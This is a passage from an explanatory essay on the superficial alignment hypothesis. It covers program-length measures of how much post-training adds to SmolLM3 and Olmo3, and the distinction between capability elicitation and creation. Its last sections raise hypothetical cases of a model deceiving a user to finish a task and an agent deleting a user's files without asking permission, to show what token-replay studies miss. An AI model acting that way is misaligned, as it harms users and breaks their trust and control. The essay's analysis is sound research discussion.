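The task complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that solves 90% of word problems on its own would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English, plan the steps and do the sums. A program with access to a language model can leave most of this to the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_\theta$ for a program that can use them, the conditional complexity is

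$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

A model is "$(b, \delta)$-adaptable" to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that pretrained models are adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to set thresholds for $b$ and $\delta$, so they measure the whole trade-off between length and score.

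### Finding short programs

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general. But any program that reaches a score shows that the complexity at that score is no greater than the program's own length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore searched for short programs in three ways, based on the earlier arguments for the hypothesis:

- Data: the program contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
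- Adapters: the program contains a small set of extra weights to add to the model's layers.
- Prompts: the program contains a compressed prompt with a few examples, and the model's weights stay as they are.

They compress text with the model's predictions, so a token of probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, and examples to which the model already assigns high probability take few bits.

An adapter stores its change to a layer as the product of two thin matrices. The change takes $q \times r \times (d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ bits, where $q$ is the number of bits per weight, $r$ is the rank (the width of the thin matrices), and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank of 1 and 16 bits per weight, this comes to 131,072 bits, compared with 268 million for the layer's full matrix.

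A program's length is the size of its Python script plus its compressed data or weights. This excludes standard software libraries and the effort of finding the program, so a short program can still be hard to find.

### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo3. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. With a 4,358-bit program, Olmo3 32B solved 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

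A program of 4,358 bits is about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph. Most of it may be overhead, because the shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the script that unpacks a prompt and runs the model takes up 3,704 bits. If this program used a prompt, its compressed examples take up only about 650 bits. A few hundred bits can't contain English and arithmetic, so the base model must have supplied nearly all of the ability behind that 72.2%.

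Compressed training data worked best for medium-length programs and adapters for the longest ones. The early experiments with small datasets, prompts and small weight changes therefore used different ways of finding programs, each suited to a different length, and don't compete as explanations.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can also use this definition to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A model may need very little information to reach a good score on a task and a great deal to reach the best one, which is why they made the score $\delta$ part of the definition. Olmo3 32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and even their largest programs barely improved on that. A shortage of examples can keep a model from reaching its best score without making the hypothesis false at lower scores. The reply is fair, but it means they can't claim that a small amount of training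 is enough for the best result.

### What post-training adds

The researchers then compared randomly initialized, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models, where post-training includes supervised fine-tuning and any later stages. The best score any program got from Olmo3 7B on GSM8K rose from 1.1% before pretraining to 67.6% after it. Reaching that score with the pretrained model took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the model's performance.

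On this account, pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training makes it cheap to reach. That is a precise version of the old suggestion that alignment "unlocks" what a model can already do. For SmolLM3, however, post-training also raised the best attainable score:

| SmolLM3 3B | Best score from the pretrained model | Best score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, word problems | 58.4% | 82.8% |
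| IFEval, checkable instructions | 49.6% | 70.5% |

Even to reach 58.4%, the pretrained model needed a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), the length at which its score levelled off. That is about as large as the model itself, whose three billion weights take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. A program that long does not fit the short-program definition of a superficial change.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All their program lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. They can't estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they can't measure $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ directly. The models' post-training also included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain why the post-trained models need such short programs. The researchers ran two further tasks to isolate this effect, but the scores in the table come from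 tasks that the post-training data covered.

The pretrained checkpoints apparently come from the end of the first stage of training. SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, which used 37.5 billion. Some of the gain from 58.4% to 82.8% could therefore come from this middle stage, which has more in common with pretraining than with alignment.

### Why large gains may still be elicitation

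The best argument for the hypothesis combines the short programs with the prompting and steering results. A few solved problems in the prompt, or about a dozen steering vectors, close most of the gap between some base models and their trained versions, and neither adds enough information to contain the ability itself.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from fine-tuning on few examples. It argues that reasoning ability is already in the pretrained weights and that fine-tuning teaches the model to use it in an explicit chain of thought. If so, every method applied after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, would be "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides".

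A large jump in a model's scores doesn't refute this, as a formula in Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, helps to show. Much reinforcement learning rewards good responses while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting distribution $p_0$. The ideal result of such training is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

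where $R$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the weight of correct answers by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the model now solves the problem about 96% of the time. It has only become much more likely to do what it already did occasionally.

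Li and Liu call this capability elicitation, and reserve "capability creation" for training that lets a model do something it could not practically do before. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so what it can practically do depends on how much sampling and computation is allowed. They call the behaviours a model can produce within such limits its "accessible support". In the example, a thousand attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 63% of the time, so the solution is accessible with a thousand attempts but not with ten. A fair test of whether training created an ability therefore has to sample the base model many times and state how many.

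### Where the hypothesis fails

The SmolLM3 results are the most direct evidence against the broad hypothesis. Even after Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained the whole pretrained model on a large set of mathematics problems, it scored about 24 points below the post-trained version. Their recipe probably wasn't optimal, and the middle stage of training may account for part of the gap. But if pretraining sets the limit on performance and later training only makes that limit easier to reach, some way of adapting the pretrained model should close the gap.

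Post-training can also add information from outside the base model, though Li and Liu point out that this depends on where the training examples come from. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, or on solutions found by search or with tools, can teach behaviours that the base model would rarely or never produce. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* also describes much of the gap between base and chat models as superficial, but suggests that reasoning ability may be less so.

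*Continually self-improving AI* claims that no amount of post-training can elicit an ability missing from pretraining. This is true almost by definition, because "elicit" means to bring out something already there. The important question is whether post-training does anything else. Calling every improvement elicitation, however many samples the base model would need to show it, makes the hypothesis impossible to refute.

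Lambert's view has changed. In his earlier Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he called the success of reinforcement learning the "ultimate endorsement" of elicitation. In the September 2026 version of his book, he expects the theory to hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment in scaling reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

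A long training run could still be mostly elicitation, because computing time doesn't measure ability. But the case for the original hypothesis drew on how little training alignment needed, and that argument weakens as post-training grows. The hypothesis describes the lightly trained chat models of 2023 reasonably well, but it goes beyond the evidence as a general claim about how developers now train reasoning models.

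### What the token studies did not measure

None of these results shows whether a model is honest. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the factuality of answers, but honesty also depends on whether a statement matches what the model itself represents. Laubrock's aligned models represented the difference between human and AI writing, yet their answers often ordered the texts the wrong way round. The models may have failed to use the information rather than tried to deceive, but the answers alone wouldn't show which. In a replay, the verdict would be only one of the many tokens compared.

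A small amount of training can unexpectedly change how a model judges whether a human or an AI wrote a text. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts. But on chat messages, which the examples didn't cover, the model tended to attribute human messages to AI and AI messages to humans.

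The studies also provide little evidence about values. They compare what two models would write in response to a set of prompts, mostly ordinary requests and plainly harmful ones. Two models could agree on every token of those answers and still behave differently when deceiving the user would help them complete a task. The comparison would miss this difference because the replayed text would contain no such situation.

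The replay used short chat answers, so it leaves out behaviour over long tasks, where small differences can accumulate. An AI agent may write tens of thousands of tokens while it edits files or runs programs, and each result affects its next step. If an agent wrote 50,000 tokens and alignment changed only the one where it chose between deleting a user's files and asking for permission first, the base and aligned models would still agree on 99.998% of tokens in a replay.
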